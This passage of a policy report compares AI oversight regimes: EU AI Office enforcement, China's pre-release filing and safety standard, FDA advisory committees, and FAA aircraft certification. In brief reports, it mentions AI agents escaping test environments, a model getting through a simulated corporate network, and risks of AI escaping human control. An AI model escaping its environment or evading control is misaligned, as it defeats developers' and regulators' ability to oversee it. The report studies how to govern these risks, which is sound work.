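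The Commission's account of the panel's work does not mention a qualified alert. The panel could have issued one without an announcement, since the regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. It may also have had little need for one, because the Office was already investigating and had asked for the panel's help. An alert would be more useful if the panel saw a danger that the Office was ignoring.

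On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

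A case based on these incidents would face a legal difficulty because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that the escapes happened during internal research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument is more plausible for a model that was already on sale, because its developer had continuing duties to assess its risks. If the exemption covers the escapes, the EU has a large gap where a pre-release review would matter most, since a model can cause harm before its developer sells it.

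### Staffing and political pressure

The AI Office had 145 staff when enforcement began, but only 38 were on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that pressed for active enforcement, estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported that enforcement would probably take more than 150 people and that the EU's rigid pay scales slowed recruitment. Britain's institute, which has no enforcement duties, has a technical staff more than twice the size of the Office's AI safety team.

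The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. AP described the expansion as already under way, but Soares reported that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also call on 60 outside scientists and can hire others to test models. Touzet herself thought the Office could make good use of its small staff by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, one of the advisory forum's co-chairs, cautioned against devoting all resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

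Staff size matters more for some powers than for others. A small team can send dozens of requests because the companies do most of the work of answering them, but checking the answers is harder. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The speed of the August requests is therefore weak evidence that the Office has enough people, and an independent evaluation of a frontier model would be much better evidence.

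Politics may be a bigger constraint. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that Washington might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the people who approve its fines also negotiate trade with the United States. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Axel Voss, a German lawmaker from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

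The Commission's defenders can also point to the Google fine, which the Commission imposed despite the risk of retaliation. Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules, and the two companies the Commission may soon investigate are among the most prominent in the United States. The AI Office also has legal protection that CAISI lacks. The White House could halt CAISI's reports because no statute required them, while only the European Parliament and the member states can take away the Commission's powers under the Act.

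But the Act mostly lets the Commission decide whether to use those powers. The Commission "may" request documents, evaluate a model or order its withdrawal, so it could legally respond to American pressure by doing nothing. Opening formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be good evidence that it is willing to resist that pressure, while dropping the matter after receiving their answers would strengthen the critics' case.

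## China's filing requirement before release

Before a company can offer a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or image generator, to the public in mainland China, it must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials test the service and can withhold the filing number until they are satisfied, so in practice the CAC can block a launch. The published tests mostly cover the content a service produces and the data its model was trained on. They do not measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon.

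### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's filing requirement comes from administrative rules that the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023 and that took effect in August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English. The rules are based on existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law.

The co-issuers were the broadcasting regulator, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning. Article 16 requires each to oversee generative AI within its existing duties but gives none of them a separate part in the filing. The police can punish public security violations, for example, and the broadcasting regulator keeps its authority over radio and television. The CAC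 alone enforces the filing requirement, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an account by the pseudonymous Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The CAC, which approves chatbots, is also an office of the Communist Party and answers to its leadership.

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the mainland public. Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, officials generally apply this requirement to every generative AI product open to the public, and Bit Wise cites accounts of them sometimes applying it to products meant only for businesses. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it.

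Research and internal use are exempt, so a company can train a frontier model and use it on its own code without filing anything. Because the Measures regulate services, a developer that only posts a model's weights (its parameters) for download arguably does not have to file either. Anyone who built a public chatbot on those weights would have to file the chatbot. The American framework also leaves out open models.

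### How a filing works

Article 17 refers companies to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a provider to file within ten working days after its service starts. That procedure still exists and is largely a formality. The CAC added a much harder procedure for generative AI, usually called "large model filing", which companies must complete before launch. The Measures do not describe this second procedure. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

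The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps:

1. The company gets a form from its provincial cyberspace office, tests its own model and writes a security assessment report.
2. It submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also provides test accounts.
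3. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
4. The provincial office sends the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and does a technical review. If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start the filing over.

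Some of the test accounts must work without the company's added content filters, so that officials can see how the model behaves by itself. These accounts may reveal less than the versions with reduced safeguards that CAISI often receives, because the model may still refuse requests as its developer trained it to. But Chinese officials can demand information that CAISI can only request. Article 19 obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help.

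An app that merely calls a model someone else has filed needs only to register with the local office, without a security assessment report.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for deciding on a large model filing. The older algorithm procedure gives officials 30 working days to accept a filing or reject it with reasons, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. Toolnavs, a directory of AI products, roughly estimates that the whole process usually takes three to six months, but it is a weak source.

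Some companies wait far longer. Apple began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in early 2025, and officials suspended the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. The CAC registered the service in 2026. By then Apple had agreed to use models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu, according to Engadget's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. Chinese users were set to get the features about two years after Americans. Apple's wait is a poor guide to the usual one because, as a foreign company, it had to find local partners.

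The Measures also do not list grounds for refusal. A company can presumably fall short by submitting poor documents or by missing one of the pass marks in the national standard. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to "fail", since the company can always adjust the model and apply again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, and a service that is never approved remains closed to the public, as if the CAC had refused it.

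### The national standard

Companies and officials judge a service against a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for filing large models. It comes from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. About 40 organizations drafted it, including universities, a research institute of the public security ministry, and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own products must pass its tests. Most outside experts influence the process through this drafting, since the Guangzhou guide gives expert panels no role in individual filings.

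The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation, gives the main tests:

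| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions meant to provoke harmful content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
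| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

With samples of 300 questions each, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects in a way officials accept, rather than avoid politics altogether.

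Companies compile their own question banks, with at least 2,000 questions for the harmful content test, and update them every month. The standard also suggests using a question bank to improve the model and then retesting it. A company could train its model to do well on its own questions, so the officials' separate tests are important. The public knows little about those tests. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies to run them, but did not name the agencies.

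In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai, a public policy scholar in Shanghai, argued that an earlier version from 2024 mattered even though it was not binding, because it was the first document in which a national body specified what an algorithm safety assessment should examine. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the final version, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

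### Dangerous capabilities

The list of 31 risks does not include skill at hacking, knowledge of how to make a pathogen, or a tendency to escape human control. Some harmful answers would count against a model, since the list includes promoting terrorism and a general category of content that other laws prohibit, but those items concern what the model writes in reply to a question. A model could meet every pass mark and still get as far through a simulated corporate network as Kimi K3 did in the American and British tests.

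Chinese experts do take such dangers seriously. TC260 publishes a separate AI Safety Governance Framework, and its 2025 edition added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The next edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. However, the framework creates no binding duties tied to a model's capabilities, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarized in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

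SemiAnalysis also looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. It found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them at or before launch. No major developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Companies may still have run such tests privately, and the CAC does not publish its own results. The report gave no comparable figure for American developers.

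China also has no clear counterpart to CAISI or the British institute. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 to serve as its equivalent, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a network of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. As of June 2025, the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

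### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The number of filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official count, which covers filings through October 31, 2026. The earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

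| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) notes that these figures count services, not models or companies. In September and October the CAC accepted 133 new filings but recorded a change to only one existing filing. Developers upgrade their models far more often than that, so most upgrades probably do not lead to an amended filing. The standard requires companies to reassess a model themselves after an important update.

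The rules now also cover more kinds of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for AI risk monitoring and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). In May the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. In September, The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that officials had begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Such a standard could make the filing more like American and British testing, depending on what it measures. Separate rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026).

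The commerce and science ministries, not the CAC, have proposed the rules that deal most directly with dangerous capabilities. On October 16 they published 40 proposed additions to China's list of controlled exports, many of them concerning AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned and 26 would need a license, and that companies already have to register such exports while the ministries finish the list. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, it uses export law to control a powerful model, and it would not by itself stop a company from offering the same tool inside China.

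Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft probably influenced these decisions, though Z.ai did security reviews before releasing a model in August, two months before the ministries published the draft.

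### Benefits and costs of the gate

Researchers disagree about whether the filing is really a license. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices, with Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, because it makes the filing number depend on two rounds of review. Chinese legal scholars have not settled the question either. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu (2025) argues that the older algorithm filing should count as a purely factual administrative act, and criticizes its unclear limits and poor disclosure. That description fits a register of algorithms already in use much better than a procedure that keeps a chatbot offline until it passes review.

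The main benefit of mandatory filing is that developers cannot avoid review by declining to take part. Officials see every domestic service that follows the rules before the public does, and they can insist on changes while the company still needs their approval. The requirement has not stopped the industry from releasing services, since the CAC accepted almost 500 filings in the first ten months of 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the government could extend the existing assessments to more severe threats. It already has the legal duty, the provincial offices and the test accounts. It would still need people who can measure a model's hacking or biological skills, which takes different expertise from judging political content. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings it had.

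The exemption for research is a further limit, because it leaves escapes during development uncovered, as the EU's exemption may also do.

The most obvious drawback of the filing requirement is delay. A wait of several months is serious when competitors release new models every few months, and Bit Wise suggests that companies may respond by launching abroad first or concentrating on business customers. In 2024, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies.

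The benefits of the filing requirement are hard to judge because the CAC publishes the services that pass but not those that fail. Outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous products it has stopped, if any. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed a filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to offer them to the public.

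The secrecy also helps the government use the filing requirement for political control. A company whose chatbot keeps failing has to guess what officials want, and the safest guess is to censor more than the rules demand, although the limit on how many questions a chatbot may refuse restrains this a little. Another country could require tests before release without testing for loyalty to the ruling party. It would still have to decide whether to publish its criteria and rejections and whether to let companies appeal, and the Chinese system offers little guidance on these choices.

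A national AI law could change the purpose of China's filing requirement. China's economic planner said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on such a law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that a draft circulated by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023 included a "negative list" of models that would need government permission before deployment. If lawmakers adopted such a list and defined it by dangerous capabilities, China would have an explicit licensing system for the models that American and British testers worry about most.

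## Drug approval and the FDA's advisory committees

The FDA can keep a new drug off the American market, a power that no American agency has over AI models. On some of its harder decisions, the FDA consults committees of outside experts, who usually end a public meeting with a recorded vote. The vote is advisory, and the agency can decide against it. Researchers have compared hundreds of these votes with the agency's later decisions.

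### The maker's burden of proof

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the agency had only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in a similar way, compares AI today to the period just before the sulfanilamide deaths.

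The drug's maker has the burden of proof, so the FDA does not have to show that the drug is harmful. At a meeting in July 2026, Sundeep Agrawal, an FDA cancer official, restated the standard as "substantial evidence of effectiveness" from "adequate and well-controlled trials", as quoted in BioSpace's *Replimune overcomes ‘messy data’ to secure positive adcomm vote for melanoma therapy*. Ambiguous evidence keeps a drug off the market, whereas an ambiguous result under Executive Order 14409 does not hold back a model.

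A company begins with laboratory and animal studies of a drug's dosing and toxicity. Trials in people usually follow in three phases. Phase 1 trials test safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 trials test for early signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials test it in a larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA staff oversee the design and conduct of the trials, but the company runs and pays for them.

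The company then submits all its results, and a review team has 6 to 10 months to decide. If the team is not satisfied, the FDA sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it will not approve the drug in its present form. The company can then apply again. Replimune, a biotechnology company, received such letters in July 2025 and April 2026 for RP1, a treatment for advanced melanoma. In June, the FDA accepted another submission for review.

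The fees companies pay for these reviews help the FDA employ enough reviewers. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to these companies, which gives them leverage over it.

### How a committee works

The FDA chooses the members of its advisory committees. According to the FDA (2026), most are physicians, researchers or statisticians, who serve terms of up to four years, and people may nominate themselves. According to Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, the committees must by law also include a consumer representative, and the agency has appointed patient representatives since 1991.

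The FDA can add temporary voting members who know the subject of a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that they made up about half the membership at the 88 meetings it examined. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that in July 2026 the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, and that the agency could wait until two days before a meeting to name the participants. The agency can therefore choose many of its advisers after it knows what the dispute is about.

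The committee's meeting on RP1 followed the usual sequence. Beforehand, the FDA published briefing documents suggesting that Replimune's statistical method had inflated the number of patients who responded, and the company's shares fell by about 38% (Carey, *Replimune’s rollercoaster*). On July 30 the members heard from FDA staff, the company, patients and physicians. They discussed whether a trial without a comparison group could give a reliable response rate, and whether RP1 itself, rather than the drug patients took with it, had shrunk the tumors.

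In its vote on the IGNYTE trial, the committee answered a narrower question than whether to approve the drug: "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" (Replimune, 2026). Ten members voted yes and three voted no, although FDA staff had called the results "unreliable and difficult to interpret". Even Lawrence Schwartz, a radiologist who voted yes, said the data were messy. The committee left it to the agency to decide whether the results met the legal standard for approval. The agency's target date for that decision was August 2, three days after the vote.

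Committee members do not always stick to the question the FDA asks. In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer committee whether camizestrant, an AstraZeneca drug, gave a meaningful benefit to breast cancer patients who switched to it before their disease visibly progressed. Some members kept returning to the lack of evidence that the drug helped patients live longer, although the trial lacked the statistical power to show that. The committee voted 6 to 3 against the drug, according to McKenzie, in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*.

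### How often the FDA follows the votes

Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the FDA acted against its committees in 22% of votes from 2008 to 2015. A study of new drug approvals from 1997 to 2006 put disagreement at 28%. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) includes both figures and draws on the minutes of all 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Daval, Teng and colleagues could match 298 votes to an FDA action, and the agency followed the committee's recommendation in 262 cases, or 88%. Chaudhry and colleagues found 85% agreement for 2017 to 2021.

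The results for new drugs depend heavily on the direction of the vote and on how long the researchers waited:

| When Daval and colleagues checked | Approved after a yes vote | Not approved after a no vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| November 30, 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

One year after the vote, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that a committee favored and approved eight that a committee opposed. By November 2022, it was holding back five favored drugs and had approved 20 opposed ones, not counting eight votes that later votes replaced. This difference probably explains why Zhang and colleagues, who followed each drug for one year, found that the FDA was usually stricter than its committees when they disagreed, while Daval and colleagues found that it was usually more lenient.

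A negative committee vote delays a drug more reliably than it stops one. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The company may have run another trial in that time, so a late approval does not necessarily mean the FDA rejected the committee's advice. But the FDA seldom asked the committee about the new evidence. Only eight drugs came back for a second vote. Six had a negative first vote and a positive second one, and the FDA approved all eight.

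The FDA also consulted its committees much less often. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and meetings on new drugs fell from 26 to eight. A separate study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees had considered over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. The 2010 share may have been unusually high, though, because *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a Journal of the American Medical Association article, reports 21% for new chemical entities approved in 2001.

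### Why agreement does not prove influence

Daval and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the high agreement between the FDA's decisions and its advisory committees' votes. The advice may persuade the agency. The agency may instead have made up its mind before the meeting, and agree with the committee because its staff look at the same trials and often reach the same conclusion. Or the FDA may organize meetings to favor the result it wants. It chooses the members, writes the briefing documents and words the question, and Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied a great deal even when the underlying issue was the same.

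The agency also chooses which drugs go to a committee. In 2021 it approved a third dose of a COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without reconvening the committee that had declined to endorse this a few months earlier. The statistics do not count such a decision as a disagreement, because the committee did not vote again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, concludes that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. That is plausible, but the figures measure only how often the agency consulted its committees, not why.

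To measure a committee's influence, researchers would need to know what the agency intended to do before each meeting and whether it then changed its plans. Published briefing documents give a partial record. In the RP1 case, the staff's doubts were public two days before the vote, so an approval soon afterward would be better evidence of influence than an approval the staff had already favored.

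### Aducanumab

The approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is the best-known case of the FDA overruling an advisory committee. One of two large trials had suggested that the drug slowed patients' decline, and the other had not. In November 2020 the committee voted almost unanimously that the evidence did not adequately show the drug worked. The FDA approved it in June 2021.

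The FDA granted accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Here the measure was the removal of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. The committee had not voted on that basis for approval, so the FDA could say that the committee had answered a different question. To the committee's members, the agency seemed to have changed the question after losing the vote, and three of them resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He was not a neutral observer of the FDA, but the study's figures come from public minutes that anyone can check.

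After the approval, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The committee could not stop the approval, but its vote gave doctors and insurers a public, expert reason to doubt the drug. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense when the FDA's review is not rigorous enough. AI has few equivalents, since most customers can start using a new model without consulting a professional obliged to protect their interests.

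### Members' financial ties

Many of the experts who know most about a drug have worked for the company that makes it or for a competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, a 2006 study found that more than a quarter of committee members had financial ties to industry, but that removing their votes would not have changed the result of any of the 221 meetings reviewed. Those members could still have influenced the results by swaying colleagues during the discussion.

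Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' financial interests with their votes. Members with ties to a single company tended to vote in its favor, while members with ties to several companies showed no such bias, according to a summary by The Milbank Quarterly (2016). An expert who consults for many companies may have less reason to please any one of them.

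Excluding every expert with a conflict of interest can leave a committee with less expertise. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. After Congress effectively barred members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and members voted for approval more often. The EU's scientific panel on AI faces the same choice about whether to exclude experts with conflicts.

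Rules on personal payments may also fail to cover indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz looked at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 and found that 38% included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the maker of the drug under review had funded the group. Members often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA can issue a waiver to a member whose ties might look improper, but it has never published these waivers. The study did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote.

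Companies can also influence who speaks. At a hearing on flibanserin, Sprout Pharmaceuticals' drug for low sexual desire in women, many speakers who urged approval had received money from Sprout or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned for the drug, according to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Flibanserin was one of the six drugs that lost a first vote and won a second.

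### The committees in 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in spring 2025, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and gene therapies, reduced the use of committees. Meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025, and no committee met on a drug between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. A senior FDA official complained that the meetings were slow and costly, that companies curated the speakers and that some members did not read the material in advance, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* (2026). The research on financial ties gives some support to the complaint about speakers. But the agency was making disputed decisions on rare-disease drugs at the time, and fewer meetings meant less public scrutiny of those decisions.

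Prasad left at the end of April 2026 and Makary followed two weeks later. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings, and several took place in July, though not all of them reassured the FDA's critics. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that one panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. The result suited Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. An agency's leaders can undermine independent advice by holding no meetings or by convening a sympathetic panel.

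In September the FDA began a nationwide search for new committee members. Diamantas, who announced it, was leaving two months later. On November 30 Kennedy named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Between the start of 2025 and Makary's resignation, at least ten people led the FDA's two main review centers (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*).

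Unlike CAISI, the FDA kept its authority over companies throughout this turnover, because a statute requires them to get its approval. Its use of advisory committees depended much more on who was in charge.

### An "FDA for AI"

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett revived an old idea when he compared model reviews with drug approval. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt had earlier proposed "an FDA for algorithms", and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined how the FDA's methods could apply to general-purpose models. The White House's draft order had little in common with these proposals. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the FDA is a civilian regulator that takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be sued over its decisions, whereas the draft relied on classified testing by the NSA.

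An FDA for AI would need a defined product to approve. A drug application covers a particular compound at a particular dose for a particular disease. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may later retrain it or give it new tools. Other companies can also build it into products that the reviewers never saw. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks that FDA-style review fits AI applications, such as a system for reading medical scans, much better than the models underneath them.

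The FDA's treatment of suppliers may offer a partial answer. A company that makes an ingredient can file confidential details about it with the agency in a "drug master file". The AI Now Institute suggests this system could be instructive for AI models. A developer could file its training data and test results once, and regulators could consult them whenever another company sought approval for an application. *Certified Safe* instead proposes approving the model itself, but only under stated conditions of use. A developer would presumably have to return to the regulator to go beyond those conditions.

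Approval also depends on endpoints, the results that a trial sets out to measure. Drug reviewers can count deaths or measure tumors, but the RP1 dispute shows that people can disagree about even these measures, since a smaller tumor does not guarantee a longer life. The AI Now Institute doubts that any set of tests could identify all the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the main obstacles include writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each one.

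Regulators might not need a complete list to begin. They could set pass marks for hacking and add biology later. Just Security argues that Executive Order 14409, despite rejecting mandatory approval, provides the foundation for it by creating a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities. But unlike a drug trial, which measures what happened to the people who took the drug, such a benchmark measures what a model could do, and it doesn't measure benefits. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because it knows roughly how many patients the drug helps. An AI regulator would have no comparable figure to weigh against a model's risks.

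The FDA's greatest advantage is that companies cannot lawfully market a drug to doctors and patients without its approval, which gives them a strong reason to produce the evidence it requires. The AI Now Institute found no equivalent control over market access for AI in the United States, where fines are often small relative to a large company's budget. China's filing requirement provides such control, but only over services offered to the public. Controlling market access also leaves some AI risks uncovered because, unlike an unsold drug, an unreleased model can cause harm if it escapes a test environment or someone steals it.

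*Certified Safe* would require permission before training as well as before release. It defends this partly on the grounds that few companies can afford to train frontier models, which makes them easier to supervise than thousands of software firms. The proposal lists unauthorized internal use as a major difficulty. Another would be a review that takes as long as the FDA's, which lasts 6 to 10 months.

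Opponents also fear political abuse. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an AI regulator would probably punish companies that the government disliked, and that the danger is greater for a product that creates speech. Recent events at the FDA give this concern some support. According to Yale Journal on Regulation, the agency introduced vouchers for drug reviews lasting only one to two months, gave political appointees a role in the initial approval decisions for drugs with vouchers, and left the eligibility criteria vague.

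Defenders of requiring approval for AI models can reply that the government already has ways to punish AI companies, as Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department show. A statute, they can argue, would at least give companies a procedure to rely on. For example, the FDA rejected Sydnexis's eye drops for nearsighted children in October 2025, but the company could appeal within the agency and obtained a committee meeting.

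The government could set up similar committees for AI models without requiring approval before release. CAISI could publish a briefing on a model, ask outside experts to vote on a specific question about it, and record their votes. Parts of the meeting would have to be closed, because publicly demonstrating a working cyberattack could help attackers. A developer could still release the model after an unfavorable vote, but its customers and insurers would know the result.

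## Aircraft certification and the delegation of inspection to manufacturers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airplane before any American airline may carry passengers in it. The FAA is therefore a deciding body, like the FDA, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This practice came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Governments that test AI models also depend heavily on what developers choose to show them.

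### How the FAA certifies an airplane

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The main steps are:

1. The manufacturer briefs the agency on its design and applies for a type certificate, which approves the design of a whole model of airplane.
2. The FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet. It can add special conditions, grant exemptions or accept another feature that gives equivalent safety.
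3. The manufacturer writes certification plans explaining which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show that the design meets each rule. The FAA evaluates the plans.
4. The manufacturer builds prototypes, and the FAA inspects them and oversees flight tests. The manufacturer has to correct any problems.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate once it has verified that the design meets every requirement.

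The manufacturer also needs a production certificate to mass-produce the design. Each finished airplane needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

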